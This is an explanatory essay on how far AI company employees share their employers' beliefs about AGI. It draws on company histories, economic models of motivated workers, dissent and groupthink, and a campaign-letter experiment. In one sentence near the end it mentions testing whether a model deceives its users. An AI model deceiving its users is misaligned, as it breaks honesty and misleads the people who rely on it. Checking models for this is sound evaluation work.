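# Mission belief among AI company staff, and how claims about AGI affect research hiring

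## What it means to share an AI company's mission

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, develop the most capable general AI models. Most of them describe their purpose as building AGI or something close to it, making it safe, or spreading its benefits. Some screen job applicants for commitment to that purpose. People who have run, staffed and financed these companies disagree about whether employees need to believe what their employer says about AGI. They often misunderstand one another because "believing in the mission" can mean several things.

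### The companies and their stated aims

The companies define AGI differently. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, uses a weaker notion, "minimal AGI", for agents that can handle many human cognitive tasks. He thought it could arrive as early as 2028, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Anthropic's staff tend to write of "powerful" or "transformative" AI, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, prefers "superintelligence", which usually means AI far smarter than people. An employee could therefore consistently accept Legg's forecast and reject the same date for AGI in OpenAI's sense.

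OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. Its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Its Charter pledges that if another project that shares OpenAI's values and takes safety seriously comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

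The wording has since changed. Fortune (2026) counted six changes to the mission statement across nine years of tax filings, and the 2025 form dropped every reference to safety. OpenAI replied that the new wording serves the same goal. In *Our principles*, published in April 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), kept the sentence about AGI and humanity but wrote mostly about wide access to AI and shared prosperity. Euronews (2026) read this as a retreat from AGI as the central concern. Altman did not repeat the pledge to step aside, but wrote that OpenAI expects periods when it must work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. Someone who joined in 2018 and someone who joined in 2026 could both sincerely agree with the mission sentence while having quite different plans in mind.

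DeepMind started in 2010 to build general AI systems, and Google later merged it with its in-house team, Google Brain. Google DeepMind's *Finding humour in AI* gives the merged company's mission as to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". That statement does not include the term AGI, though Google DeepMind says elsewhere that AGI could ultimately drive one of the greatest transformations in history.

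Meta's AI research began as an academic-style lab under Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner. In June 2025 Zuckerberg gathered the company's AI projects into a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and told staff in a memo obtained by Fortune (2025) that superintelligence was "coming into sight". A month later, in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* (2025), he promised a version of it that would empower everyone. Another Fortune article (2025) argued that Meta's central purpose was still to improve the products that sell its advertising, while start-ups such as Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab had made AGI or superintelligence theirs.

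### The split that produced Anthropic

Anthropic began with a dispute among people who largely agreed about where AI was heading. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left the company at the end of 2020. In 2021 he, his sister Daniela and a dozen other former OpenAI employees started Anthropic (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's mission is to ensure that the world safely makes the transition to transformative AI.

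In Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), Amodei said the group held two beliefs more strongly than most of their colleagues did. The first was that models keep improving, almost without end, as developers put more computing power into them. The second was that this scaling does not give a model its values, so developers also need alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue what its makers intend.

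In early 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said that OpenAI's leaders had been on board with the scaling hypothesis, even though many other people inside and outside the company were not. The group doubted whether those leaders took seriously the need to build the technology in the right way. So on his account, the two sides had the same forecast but parted over whether OpenAI, under those leaders, would keep the promise it had already made in public to be careful. In a June 2026 interview that Business Today (2026) reported, he said he saw no point in arguing with people whose vision he did not share and whom he did not trust.

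This is one side's account, from a man whose company markets itself as the safer choice. A Wall Street Journal investigation, carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima, confirmed the safety concerns but found that competition for power and credit also contributed to the departure.

### Belief, commitment and endorsement

The split is hard to describe with the single phrase "believing in the mission". It takes at least three.

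Mission belief means accepting the factual claims behind a company's stated aim, for example that AGI is near and will transform the world. Here, a believer accepts those claims and a sceptic doubts them; both terms are neutral. Mission commitment is the willingness to put the stated aim before pay, share value or status, whatever one's forecasts. Strategy endorsement is the view that this particular company's actions serve the aim. Amodei's group had the belief and, by their own account, the commitment, but did not endorse the company's strategy.

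Someone can believe an AI company's claims about AI without endorsing its strategy, as Anthropic's case for existing shows. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues), which sets out the values Anthropic wants its model Claude to have, says that AI might be among the most dangerous technologies in human history and calls the company's decision to build it anyway a "calculated bet". The reasoning is that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others. An employee can accept everything about the danger and still refuse the bet, without being sceptical about AGI. She may deny that powerful AI is coming regardless of what the company does, because each new competitor makes the others hurry. Or she may grant that it is coming but doubt that a company can stay careful while it races.

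Commitment is harder to observe. Askell and colleagues also write that commercial success is central to Anthropic's mission, since it allows research on frontier models and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms. If that is right, what helps sales usually also helps the mission, and an outsider can tell which one an employee is working for only when the two conflict. Anthropic's interviewers have posed such a conflict to at least one applicant, asking how they would feel if the company dropped its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero, Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026). On its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, Anthropic uses softer wording for non-technical jobs, asking for "a genuine interest in the mission", which a sceptic could honestly offer.

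The invented employees below cover the combinations that matter most.

| Employee | Mission belief | Mission commitment | Strategy endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, a safety researcher, expects AGI within five years, fears it, and thinks her employer's release schedule makes the danger worse | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ben, an engineer, doubts that AGI is coming but enjoys the technical problems and likes his colleagues | No | No | No opinion |
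| Carla, a product manager, is sure AGI is near and joined early for the shares | Yes | No | Yes |
| David, a policy analyst, thinks AGI is decades away but would give up his bonus to keep a harmful model off the market, and trusts the company to do the same | No | Yes | Yes |
| Esther, an early employee, expects AGI soon, would see her shares go to nothing for the mission, and thinks the company is the world's best hope | Yes | Yes | Yes |

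Carla and David are hard cases for a company that hires on belief. Carla would do very well in a conversation about the future of AI. But her belief may also be why she would fight a costly delay, because her equity (her shares and share options) promises to be worth more the nearer AGI is and the better her employer's chances of building it. David would do badly in the same conversation and then vote for the delay. Ben might do excellent work for years without anyone learning what he thinks of AGI, until a rival offers him more money. Ana is the believer most likely to cause trouble. Esther could be the person who holds the company to its word or the last one to notice that it has broken it, and we can't tell which from the three columns.

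### How the belief became common

When DeepMind started, most AI researchers worked on narrower problems than general intelligence, and talk of human-level machines could make a researcher less credible. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that he could not overstate how unlikely the scaling hypothesis had still seemed in 2019 and 2020. His group was then measuring trends on models that cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train, and forecasting that the same trends would hold at $10 billion. By 2023 he was telling Fortune that the idea had become "much more widely accepted", and by 2025 Meta, an advertising company, had a superintelligence lab.

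Although the idea of AGI became widely accepted, people still disagreed about when it would arrive. In early 2025 Amodei was 70 or 80 percent confident that models would match Nobel laureates across many fields within roughly two to four years. Fortune (2026) reported that Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind to build AGI and now runs Google DeepMind, said at Davos in January 2026 that the systems of the day were "nowhere near" human-level AGI. Hassabis is not sceptical about AGI itself, but a company that hired only people with short forecasts would have rejected him.

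The change probably made applying to an AI company weaker evidence that someone believes in its mission. Someone who joined DeepMind in 2010 was joining a small company whose aim many peers found odd, which suggests some sympathy with that aim. Now the pay and prestige would attract people who had never thought about AGI. Amodei seems to worry about this. A source told Axios that he has questioned whether newer employees are joining Anthropic for the right reasons.

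### Who thinks staff must believe

Miles Brundage spent more than six years at OpenAI, where he last led a team that worked on how the company and society should prepare for AGI. In August 2026 he remarked that OpenAI had hired many "mission-ignorant" people. A company can remedy ignorance by teaching its current staff, whereas disbelief would require it to screen applicants or tolerate the disagreement. Brundage's own career also complicates any simple call to hire believers, because he believed in the mission and still left in October 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that he complained of growing limits on what he could publish and hoped to warn people about AI more effectively from outside, since the public often dismisses such warnings as hype when they come from industry.

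Company leaders give more practical reasons for wanting shared purpose. In a 2025 memo, Altman made clear that he preferred "missionaries" to "mercenaries". Anthropic tells applicants that a common mission lets staff act quickly together, where competing goals would pull them in several directions, and that the mission is "the final arbiter in our decisions". This argument about coordination and trust would support hiring people committed to the same aim, but it gives much less reason to insist that they share the same forecast.

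Roy Bahat, a venture capitalist who has invested in AI for more than a decade, argues nearly the opposite in *Researchers United?*, an early 2025 essay for Brookings. He says technical staff have power over their bosses because very few people can advance the abilities of the best models, and losing them could be fatal to a company. Standout researchers earn $5 million or more a year, and an AI technologist once told him that perhaps 100 people knew how to make a state-of-the-art model at all. Bahat thinks technical staff are also better placed than their bosses to use this power well, because they hear more criticism, have less pride at stake in changing their minds and have less reason to maximise the share price at all costs. He calls them society's first and last line of defence. Their readiness to object is therefore worth protecting, and he urges them to resist the temptation at some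 labs to hire only "true believers" who "will be less critical".

That last clause is the weakest part of the argument. Bahat offers no evidence that believers criticise less, and one of his own examples of staff power suggests otherwise, since the people who quit OpenAI to found Anthropic were among the strongest believers there. His claim about share prices is also hard to reconcile with the pay he describes, though he concedes that the line between worker and owner is blurry in these companies. Perhaps he should worry about staff who endorse strategy uncritically, and so more about the Esthers than the Anas.

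LeCun's career challenges people who believe in AGI because he has led AI research while rejecting the idea. While still at Meta, he told a Paris audience, in a talk quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, that his team avoided the term AGI because human intelligence is itself quite specialised. He was blunter by late 2025, when The Decoder quoted him as saying that there is "no such thing as general intelligence" and that people who expect AGI in a year or two are "completely delusional". Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but said a brain is still general in the sense that its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

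LeCun held a senior research post at Meta for twelve years, five as founding director of its AI lab and seven as chief AI scientist, according to Fortune (2025). As he was leaving, he described the company's new recruits as "completely LLM-pilled", meaning they were sure that large language models, the text-predicting systems behind today's chatbots, lead to superintelligence. The Decoder reported that he told an interviewer that, as a matter of scientific integrity, he could not keep quiet about his view that these models are a dead end for reaching superintelligence. He is now executive chairman of a new company, AMI Labs, according to LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*. The company has raised $1 billion, according to CGAL (2026), an open-source software project that AMI Labs funds.

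So a person can reject the usual claims about AGI and still lead AI research at the highest level. LeCun disputes the term AGI, the predicted dates and the method, but he wants machines that understand the physical world, remember and plan, and he has founded a company on his alternative. That makes him more like a believer in a rival mission than like Ben, so his example is weak evidence that conviction is unnecessary. He also left Meta as it was turning towards the method he rejects.

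He also makes an argument about research quality. In 2026 he told VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, that the labs poach the same engineers and chase the same benchmarks until nobody can risk deviating, and French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that he called the result a monoculture. Anthropic's founders could answer that they were part of a small group that backed scaling when most of the field thought it implausible, and that the models did keep improving. Both he and the founders have companies to promote, and neither account shows what would have happened with a more mixed staff.

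That leaves three empirical questions. Does mission belief improve research by keeping people on problems others have written off, or does it narrow what they try? When a safety decision would cost the company money, does upholding it depend on staff believing in the mission, or on commitment, which a sceptic may have and a believer may lack? And do believers stay quiet when their leaders go wrong, as Bahat expects, or are they the ones who object and leave?

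## What economic theory predicts when staff share a belief

Economists studied employees who care about their employer's purpose, and firms where everyone thinks alike, long before there were companies trying to build AGI. Four of their models are relevant to the dispute over mission belief, although they were developed mainly to study charities, banks and merging firms. The model most favourable to hiring people who believe in the mission treats such hiring as a way to save on pay.

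### Cheaper effort

Besley and Ghatak (2005), in *Competition and incentives with motivated agents*, model a worker who shares her organisation's mission and so gains something when its projects succeed, over and above any bonus. In a simplified version, effort is a number between 0 and 1 and equals the chance that a project succeeds. Success brings the worker a bonus b from the company and a mission payoff m from her own satisfaction. Effort e costs her e²/2, so each extra bit of effort hurts more than the last. She chooses e to make

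e(b + m) − e²/2

as large as possible, and the answer is e = b + m. Effort equals bonus plus mission payoff.

Suppose an AI company wants effort of 0.6. An engineer with a mission payoff of 0.4 will supply it for a bonus of 0.2, while an engineer indifferent to the mission needs a bonus of 0.6. The company pays the bonus only if the project succeeds, which happens 60% of the time, so the expected bonus is 0.12 for the committed engineer and 0.36 for the indifferent one. Both engineers end up equally well off, but the committed one gets two-thirds of her reward as satisfaction, which saves the company 0.24 in expected bonuses.

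If success is worth 1 to the company and it chooses the bonus that is best for itself, it will offer the committed engineer 0.3 and the indifferent one 0.5. The committed engineer is paid less but works more, 0.7 against 0.5. An AI company should therefore look for people who share its mission and rely less on bonuses, and people should tend to join employers whose missions they share.

Pay at the top of the industry doesn't fit that prediction, if Bahat's figures for standout researchers are right. These researchers may have small mission payoffs, or several companies may profess such similar aims that a committed researcher can get her mission payoff at any of them and let them bid for her skill.

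The equation doesn't specify where the 0.4 comes from. A natural way to calculate it is to multiply how much the worker cares about the aim by how likely she thinks the project is to serve it. Someone whose level of caring is 0.5 and who puts the chance at 80% has a mission payoff of 0.4, as does someone whose level is 0.8 and who puts the chance at 50%. A forecast about AGI affects only the likelihood. Carla, who believes in AGI but joined for the shares, has a mission payoff of zero and needs the same bonus as Ben, who doubts the whole idea. David cares a great deal but thinks AGI is decades away. On a project that matters only if AGI comes soon, he might put the chance at 10%, which gives him a payoff of 0.08, so he would need a bonus of 0.52. But he might need no bonus to help keep a harmful model off the market this year.

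Mission commitment makes staff cheaper only on work that they think serves the mission. Ana thinks her employer is releasing models too fast, so her mission payoff from a faster release is negative. If that payoff is −0.2, she would need a bonus of 0.8 to supply effort of 0.6, and the expected bill would be 0.48, a third more than for Ben.

Besley and Ghatak also warn that matching workers to missions can make an organisation conservative and slow to innovate. If the company changes its aim and the committed engineer's payoff drops from 0.4 to 0.1, the company must offer a bonus of 0.5 to keep her effort at 0.6, which raises its bonus bill from 0.12 to 0.30. A charity might find this a nuisance, but it could be useful in a company that has promised the public to put safety first, because staff hired for that promise make it expensive to abandon.

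### What like-minded staff gain and lose

People who share a goal can still disagree about how to achieve it. *Culture Clash* (Van den Steen, 2009), a study of why mergers go wrong, treats corporate culture as shared beliefs and values and works out what a firm gains and loses from them. It finds that in like-minded firms, managers delegate more and monitor less, and staff work harder, are more satisfied, coordinate faster, communicate more, and spend less time lobbying the boss. But these firms also experiment less and collect less information.

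A hypothetical example shows how both sides can follow from the assumption that people trust their own judgement. A research manager is 90% sure that making a model larger will solve a problem and that a rival method won't. If her engineer agrees, she can leave him alone, because he will do what she would have done. If he is 90% sure of the rival method, she thinks the project has only a 10% chance of success if she leaves him alone. So she gives orders and checks up on him, and he works half-heartedly on a plan he thinks is wrong. Suppose this reduces the project's value by 30%.

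Now suppose a preliminary experiment could settle which method works, at a cost of 0.2 when the finished project is worth 1. The manager with the like-minded engineer expects a payoff of 0.9 without the experiment and 0.8 with it, so she skips it. The manager with the doubting engineer expects only 0.63 without it (0.9 × 0.7). She expects 0.8 with it, because the result will either convince him or show her that she was wrong, so she runs the experiment.

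If the manager's 90% confidence is justified, the like-minded pair averages 0.9 and the divided pair 0.8. If the true odds are even, the like-minded pair averages 0.5, while the divided pair still gets 0.8. So whether agreement helps depends on how much confidence the shared belief deserves, which the people who share it are badly placed to judge.

Shared forecasts give company leaders a better argument than common aims do. Two researchers who both want AGI to go safely, one expecting it in three years and the other in thirty, will choose different projects and will each be tempted to supervise the other. A shared forecast saves time in that case, but only for people whose daily decisions depend on it. An engineer who keeps the billing system running doesn't need closer monitoring because of what he thinks about AGI.

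Firms can also become like-minded without a policy of hiring believers. Van den Steen, in *On the Origin of Shared Beliefs (and Corporate Culture)*, argues that when performance depends on making correct decisions, people prefer colleagues who share their assumptions, since such colleagues "will do the right thing". Colleagues then learn from the same experiences, which brings their beliefs closer together. An interviewer who sincerely looks for good judgement may therefore select for agreement, because applicants who agree with her will seem to have good judgement.

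### Ten reviewers with one blind spot

A company can lose much of the benefit of having several reviewers if they all overlook the same things. Suppose ten people review a new model before release, and each has a 30% chance of spotting a certain serious flaw. If they work independently, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.7^10, or about 3%, so they catch it 97% of the time. If they think so much alike that they all miss whatever one of them misses, they catch it 30% of the time, the same as a single reviewer.

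Motivation can't easily make up the difference. If shared conviction made every reviewer more diligent and raised each one's chance of catching the flaw to 0.5, the ten like-minded reviewers would still catch it only half the time. Replacing one of them with an independent reviewer would raise the panel's chance to 51%, even if each reviewer's chance stayed at the original 0.3 and the other nine still shared a blind spot. That first outsider adds 21 percentage points, while the tenth reviewer in a fully independent panel adds about one.

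Independent reviewers also raise more false alarms. If each of the ten has a 5% chance of objecting to a sound model, an independent panel will raise at least one objection to about 40% of sound models, compared with 5% for a panel whose members all reach the same judgment. Someone then has to sort the real problems from the false alarms, and a company in a hurry may get used to dismissing every objection.

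Whether reviewers miss the same flaws matters more than whether they believe in AGI, so the 97% is also not an argument for hiring people who doubt it. A believer and a sceptic who trained in the same department and rely on the same tests may share a blind spot about software security, while two believers, one a biologist and one a cryptographer, may share almost no blind spots in that area. LeCun's complaint about a monoculture describes this problem better than a count of believers does. A belief about AGI would itself create a blind spot only for flaws that the belief makes hard to see, such as harms that a reviewer dismisses as trivial beside the transformation they expect.

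### Staff who make a leader heed the evidence

Employees who spot a flaw in a project achieve little if the leader launches it anyway. *Optimal Dissent in Organizations* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2009) explains how employees can influence that decision without winning an argument or even complaining. In the model, a decision maker has the evidence and picks a project, and an implementer, who may or may not have the evidence, carries it out. Each has a favourite project, and dissent means that their favourites differ.

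Suppose a leader must choose whether to launch a model now or rebuild part of it first, and an engineer must do the work. Both see the evidence, which favours each option half the time. If the engineer does the work, the favoured option succeeds with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.4. Neither option succeeds without her work. The leader values a successful launch at 1 and a successful rebuild at 0.4. The engineer works only if she expects to gain more than 0.35, the amount needed to make up for her effort.

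An engineer who shares the leader's taste values a successful launch at 1 and a successful rebuild at 0.6. Even when the evidence favours rebuilding, she expects 0.4 from a launch, which is enough to get her to work. The leader expects 0.4 from launching and 0.32 from rebuilding, so he launches against the evidence.

If the engineer's values are reversed, to 0.6 for a launch and 1 for a rebuild, she expects only 0.24 from a launch against the evidence. She won't put in the work, so the leader does better to rebuild. When the evidence favours a launch, she expects 0.48 from it and does the work, though she would have preferred a rebuild. Her preference therefore leads the leader to follow the evidence in both cases.

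| Engineer | Evidence favours launch | Evidence favours rebuild | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the leader's taste (launch 1, rebuild 0.6) | Launch, 80% | Launch, 40% | 60% |
| Mild dissenter (launch 0.6, rebuild 1) | Launch, 80% | Rebuild, 80% | 80% |
| Strong dissenter (launch 0.4, rebuild 1) | Rebuild, 40% | Rebuild, 80% | 60% |

The strong dissenter expects just 0.32 from even a well-supported launch and won't work on it, so the leader has to rebuild when he shouldn't. This makes her no more useful than the yes-woman. Landier and colleagues count this loss of motivation as the main drawback of dissent. It limits what an AI company could gain by hiring people who dislike its plans, because dissenters are useful only if good evidence can still persuade them.

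The result also depends on the engineer seeing the evidence. If the leader keeps it to himself, the mild dissenter knows only that he always wants to launch. She expects the launch to succeed 60% of the time, values it at 0.36, and goes to work. A company that lets only a few people see its safety tests could therefore lose the benefit of mild dissenters, however many it hires.

Landier and colleagues find a second benefit of reluctant staff, which can persist despite some secrecy. When staff can vary how hard they work, a leader loses output if he chooses an option that he favours and they don't. If he chooses it anyway, they can infer that he has probably seen persuasive evidence, so they work harder than they otherwise would. Enthusiastic staff learn nothing from the same choice, because he would have made it with or without such evidence.

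Bahat urged staff to resist the hiring of "true believers" without explaining how employees' doubts would change what a company does. Economic theory offers a mechanism, but it depends on differences in what people want. Esther may agree entirely about AGI with a leader who loves launching, but she will restrain him if she cares more than he does about getting the release right, while a sceptic who enjoys shipping products will not.

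### How denial spreads through a firm

In the models so far, everyone reads the evidence correctly. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) examines when members of a group stop doing so, and when one member's refusal to face bad news makes the others refuse as well.

In his model, the members of a group share a venture and all receive the same news about its prospects. They have reason to keep investing effort only if the news is good, but they can also explain bad news away, forget it and carry on. This is tempting because people live with their expectations before they learn the outcome, and hope is more pleasant than dread. But each member knows she might have suppressed bad news, so she discounts her own optimism.

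Denial spreads among colleagues when their continued effort after bad news makes matters worse. Each colleague in denial then makes the truth more frightening, which strengthens the temptation for others to ignore it. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion". If the effort still helps, as in a team sport or a sound but unexciting business, colleagues who ignore the news make its effects less severe, so it is easier for others to face.

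A numerical example shows how the same group can settle into either habit. Suppose a venture will be worth 1 to each member if the news is good, and −1 if the news is bad and everyone carries on. The prior probability of good news is 80%, but the news turns out to be bad. Each member's outcome depends one-fifth on her own effort and four-fifths on her colleagues' effort. Effort lowers her payoff by 0.1, and her feelings about the future weigh a quarter as much as the outcome itself.

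- Among realists, everyone else stops, so a member who faces the truth gets 0. If she denies it, she spends 0.1 on effort, brings a loss of 0.2 on herself and enjoys 0.25 worth of hope, a total of −0.05. She faces the truth.
- Among deniers, the others carry on and will cost her 0.8 whatever she does. Facing the truth adds 0.2 of dread, for a total of −1. If she joins in, she bears the full loss of 1 and the effort of 0.1, but has 0.15 of hope, because she still puts the chance of good news at 80%. That comes to −0.95, so she joins in.

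The news, the people and the stakes are the same in both groups. Bénabou's general condition for this double outcome is

(1 − q)(θH − θL) < (1 − α)(−θL),

where q is the chance of good news, θH and θL are the venture's values after good and bad news, and 1 − α is the share of a member's fate that depends on the others. In the example, 0.4 is less than 0.8, so the condition holds. If members controlled 70% of their own fate, the right-hand side would fall to 0.3 and only realism would survive.

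According to Bénabou, the ventures most at risk involve new and complex technology that is usually profitable but has a small chance of disaster, and their members have few ways out. AI companies fit the description of the technology rather well, but it is less clear that their staff have few ways out. A researcher whom every rival wants to hire can easily leave, but equity that she can't yet sell still ties her finances to the company. Employees may also hold on to shares they are free to sell. Bénabou notes that Enron's employees held on average 58% of their pension portfolios in company stock and mostly never moved out, although they could have done so at nearly any point. And if the feared outcome is a catastrophe for everyone, a researcher can't escape it by changing employers. Bénabou puts global warming in this class of problems, which a single person has little power to affect.

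He also thinks optimism can be valuable when starting a business and dangerous once the organisation has grown and taken on higher-stakes ventures. DeepMind in 2010 could have wasted its investors' money and its founders' time, but a company that releases models to hundreds of millions of people has much more bad news to avoid.

The form denial takes depends on which news would be bad for staff, so mission belief is not necessarily a symptom of it. An employee with a large shareholding might deny that AGI is further off than the company says, which would look like fervent belief. The same employee might equally deny that the company's next model is dangerous, which would look like scepticism about the danger. Staff who never talk about catastrophe could therefore be in deeper denial than staff at another firm who talk about it constantly.

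Bénabou's result on hierarchies suggests that who runs a company matters more than how it screens ordinary applicants. Workers risk their jobs if a manager loses touch with reality, whereas a manager has little to lose if some workers are too hopeful. When this difference in risk is large enough, workers copy their manager's attitude to bad news and hardly influence it in return. If a few key researchers have the power that Bahat describes, the difference should be smaller at an AI company than in most firms, at least between leaders and those researchers.

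The model also explains why a company might sincerely promise to listen to dissenters and then turn on the first one to speak. Before any news arrives, a member of the invented group has an expected payoff of 0.92 if everyone will be realistic and 0.65 if everyone will be in denial. Part of the difference arises because people in denial don't trust good news, so they can't fully enjoy good times. The whole group therefore gains by protecting dissenters in advance. Once bad news has arrived and people have already put in their effort, a dissenter only takes away their hope, so a promise to decide at that point how to treat critics gives them little protection.

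Bénabou drew his evidence from case studies and official inquiries into disasters such as the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*. He acknowledged that nobody had yet formally studied motivated belief across a whole firm. The most telling finding he cites is that managers who packaged mortgages into securities before the 2008 crash were more likely than property lawyers, or financial analysts who covered other industries, to buy a house at the top of the market. Since they were risking their own money, this suggests they believed in the market and weren't cynically selling a bubble.

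Staff can also agree in public with a belief they don't hold. In Canice Prendergast's 1993 paper, *A Theory of Yes Men*, a manager wants to know whether subordinates have worked hard to gather information. As Bénabou summarises it, the manager judges this subjectively, so subordinates bend their reports towards what they expect the manager to have found. The reports are distorted even though the manager wants the truth and the subordinates keep their own opinions. If leaders at an AI company take a forecast that AGI will arrive soon as a sign that someone has been paying attention, employees will soon learn to give one.

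Colleagues can produce the same effect on one another. Li and Van den Steen (2019), in *Birds of a Feather . . . Enforce Social Norms?*, show how shared beliefs give rise to social norms and why people may enforce norms that go against their own beliefs, until an organisation's norms no longer match what its members think. They find this more likely in attractive organisations, presumably because members there have more to lose by seeming not to fit in. Leading AI companies are among the most attractive employers. Outsiders would hear much the same thing from staff who are yes-men, staff who are in denial and staff who have weighed the evidence and agree. Anonymous questions could identify the yes-men but not the people in denial, who would give the same answers in private as in public.

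### Forecasts that nobody can check yet

These models assume that people know what the mission is or will find out whether they were right. AGI claims are disputed forecasts, which changes what the models imply.

The bonus in Besley and Ghatak's model depends on a success that both employer and worker can recognise. A company can tell whether a product shipped or a test score rose, but it can't tell whether a piece of work made the arrival of AGI go better for humanity. It will therefore pay for what it can measure and rely on commitment for the rest. This strengthens the case for hiring committed people, but it also means two of them can work hard toward opposing goals for years, each thinking the other is doing harm.

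In the research manager's case, disagreement helped only because a practical experiment could settle it. No such experiment will show whether AGI is five years away. Without one, the divided pair has an unhappy engineer and a project worth 0.63 by the manager's estimate, and the like-minded pair does better whatever the true odds are. On questions that can't be tested, differences in belief may therefore be more useful between companies than within one. On this view, LeCun's departure to found a company based on his own method would be good for both Meta and the field.

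Denial is also harder to identify outside Bénabou's model, in which every member receives plainly good or bad news and a member in denial suppresses what she saw. LeCun calls people who forecast AGI very soon delusional, but he hasn't shown that they are suppressing anything. They may have looked at the same results and honestly reached a different conclusion. A fair charge of groupthink would require showing that staff explain away evidence about their own model when they accept the same kind of evidence about a rival's.

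Amodei's early-2025 forecast about models that match Nobel laureates can be checked between early 2027 and early 2029. Staff who wrote down beforehand what would change their minds would find it harder to forget bad news. Facts about a particular model, such as whether it deceives its users in tests, can already be checked. The theory is therefore a better guide to how staff will handle a single release decision than to whether they should believe in AGI.

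### Responsible staff, irresponsible company

An AI company may still act irresponsibly even if its staff see the evidence, accept it and care about the public.

Shares can't fall below zero, so they lose no more value in a catastrophe that kills everyone than in a bankruptcy. Suppose a company can launch a model now, with a 1% chance of such a catastrophe, or wait, with a 2% chance of going bankrupt, and that profits are otherwise the same. Someone who looked only at the share price would launch, because that gives a 99% chance of keeping the money instead of 98%, but nearly every employee would rather wait.

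The launch can still go ahead. People who would refuse to take part may never apply, or may burn out and leave early. The company may keep its test results within a small team, so that the engineers who build the model work in good faith, like the mild dissenter who couldn't see the evidence. Even fully informed engineers face a coordination problem. Suppose the launch needs 100 engineers, the company can quickly replace up to 19, and 20 refusals at once would stop it. An engineer who refuses loses her job, which is worth 1 to her, while stopping the launch is worth 10 to each engineer. If she expects only five colleagues to refuse, she would lose 1 and achieve nothing by joining them. If all the engineers expect this, none will refuse, and the launch will happen even though each of them would have given up her job to prevent it.

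This can happen without anyone planning it. Dividing work into teams, limiting access to sensitive results and replacing people who won't do their jobs are ordinary business practices, and firms that follow them tend to last longer.

Greater commitment doesn't solve the coordination problem by itself. Even if the value of stopping the launch rises from 10 to 50, the engineer who expects five others to refuse still achieves nothing by refusing. Commitment may even make employees more willing to launch. If commercial success is central to the mission, as it is in Anthropic's constitution for Claude, bankruptcy is a disaster for the mission too, so a committed employee has a selfless reason to launch. The argument for keeping a careful company powerful could be correct, but staff at several rival companies find it persuasive, and only one of those companies can be the most careful.

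There are good replies to this argument. Real companies don't look only at the share price, and founders who keep control can choose to wait. Replacing people takes time, and the replacements are usually less skilled. If the necessary skills are as rare as Bahat's informant guessed, two or three refusals might be enough where the example needed 20. The premise that nearly everyone would prefer to wait may also be wrong. Many employees of any large company treat their work as just a job and have no settled view of where its products are leading, so there may be no cautious majority for the company to override.

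The argument is also hard to disprove, because someone who finds no sign that a company hires compliant people can always suppose that it does so more subtly. It becomes testable when tied to facts that an outsider could in principle establish, such as whether the engineers who build a model can read its safety results before release, and how many weeks the company needs to replace an engineer who refuses to comply.

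## What experiments show about mission, pay and disagreement

Researchers have tested several of these predictions by randomly assigning people, mostly students, freelancers and village health workers, to causes, wages or job adverts. None of these experiments involved an AI company's staff, applicants or adverts. But random assignment avoids a problem that an AI company faces when it studies its own employees. If the committed ones work harder, that may only be because hard-working people seek out employers with a mission.

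### Working for the other side

In *Motivating Agents*, Carpenter and Gong (2016) measured how a mission affects effort. They needed a cause that some people would actively dislike, which is hard to find among charities, so they used the 2012 US presidential election. According to their 2013 working paper, they surveyed students about their politics and began laboratory sessions about two weeks later, with 207 students in all. Each student had 15 minutes to address and stuff letters to independent voters in a contested Ohio county, on behalf of either Barack Obama or Mitt Romney, whichever they were randomly assigned. The pay was $20, and some students also got 50 cents or a dollar for each finished letter.

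Students working for the candidate they favoured finished 15.6 letters on average, 72% more than the 9.1 finished by students working for his opponent. Paying students per letter narrowed the gap.

| Average letters finished | $20 only | $20 plus payment per letter | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working for the favoured candidate | 14.65 | 16.57 | 13% |
| Working for the opponent | 6.33 | 11.75 | 86% |

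In the simplified motivated-agents model, a bonus adds the same amount of effort whatever the worker thinks of the mission. In this experiment, it raised opponents' average output by 5.4 letters and supporters' by only 1.9, perhaps because supporters were already working about as fast as they could. In an earlier unpaid round for their own college, the students had averaged about 14 letters. At 50 cents a letter, these averages imply that each additional letter cost about $4.30 from a supporter and $1.10 from an opponent.

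Most of the 72% difference came from students who refused to do the work. About a third of the students working for a candidate they didn't support finished no letters, compared with one of the 104 supporters. Among students who did some work, supporters finished only 19% more.

Carpenter and Gong also looked at students who seemed indifferent. In the survey, each student could split $100 with a campaign or keep it all. Those who kept it all finished 12.8 letters, compared with 15.8 for the remaining supporters and 7.3 for the remaining opponents. This comparison is weaker because indifference wasn't randomly assigned, but it suggests that an employer loses more from opposition than from indifference.

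This matters for AI companies because people who doubt that AGI is coming usually don't oppose the company's work. Ben, who has these doubts but enjoys the technical problems, resembles the indifferent students. Ana, who expects AGI and thinks her employer is making it more dangerous, is closer to a Democrat stuffing envelopes for Romney. An interviewer who tested only for belief in AGI would reject Ben and hire Ana.

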